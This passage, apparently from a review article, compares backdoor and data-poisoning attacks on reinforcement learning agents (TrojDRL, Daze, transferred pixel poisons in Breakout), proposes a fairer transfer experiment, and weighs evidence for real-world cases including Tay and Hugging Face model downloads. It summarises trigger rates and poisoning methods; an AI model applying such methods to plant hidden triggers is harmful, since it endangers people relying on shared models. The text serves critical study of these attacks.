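| Liu and colleagues | The opponent | Obeying the trigger makes the opponent lose | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Camera images and part of training | Direct training on the desired action | Yes |
| Foley and colleagues, transfer test | Pixels, by at most 8/255 | Pixel changes fitted to another agent's gradients | No |

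The closest comparison is in Breakout, where TrojDRL and Daze both made PPO agents take the chosen action in about 98% of cases, with a trigger in 0.3% of training steps. Foley and colleagues' transferred poisons altered every screen that PPO agents learned from in the same game, but the chosen action had a probability of 0%. TrojDRL and Daze needed to poison far less data, but their attackers could make agents do worse if they took any other action. Foley and colleagues' attacker could not, so the success of TrojDRL and Daze is not evidence that faint pixel changes transfer between agents.

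These experiments also don't show that pixel changes cannot transfer. A fairer experiment would keep the game, the victim and the trigger the same and vary only the consequences of ignoring the trigger. If ignoring it carries no penalty, the agent has no incentive to respond, and its response should disappear. Researchers could then add pixel changes computed on a surrogate and see whether any of the response returns. If it did, that would be evidence of transfer that does not depend on control of the rewards or the environment.

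### Cases outside the laboratory

In all of these experiments, researchers attacked agents they had trained themselves. There appears to be no public record of anyone using these methods to poison a reinforcement learning agent in operational use. The nearest thing is a feasibility study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States.

Li and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, as a real example of harmful training data. In 2016 a coordinated group of Twitter users got it to produce racist messages just by talking to it, without needing a surrogate. But Tay was a chatbot, and the episode involved neither false rewards nor a hidden trigger.

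Liu and colleagues argue that the opportunity for such attacks is growing, because developers have downloaded pre-trained models from Hugging Face more than 2.6 billion times. They also cite an audit that found exploitable security flaws in more than 40% of such models. But a security flaw is not a backdoor in an agent's behaviour, and neither figure is evidence that anyone has released a poisoned opponent or simulator.
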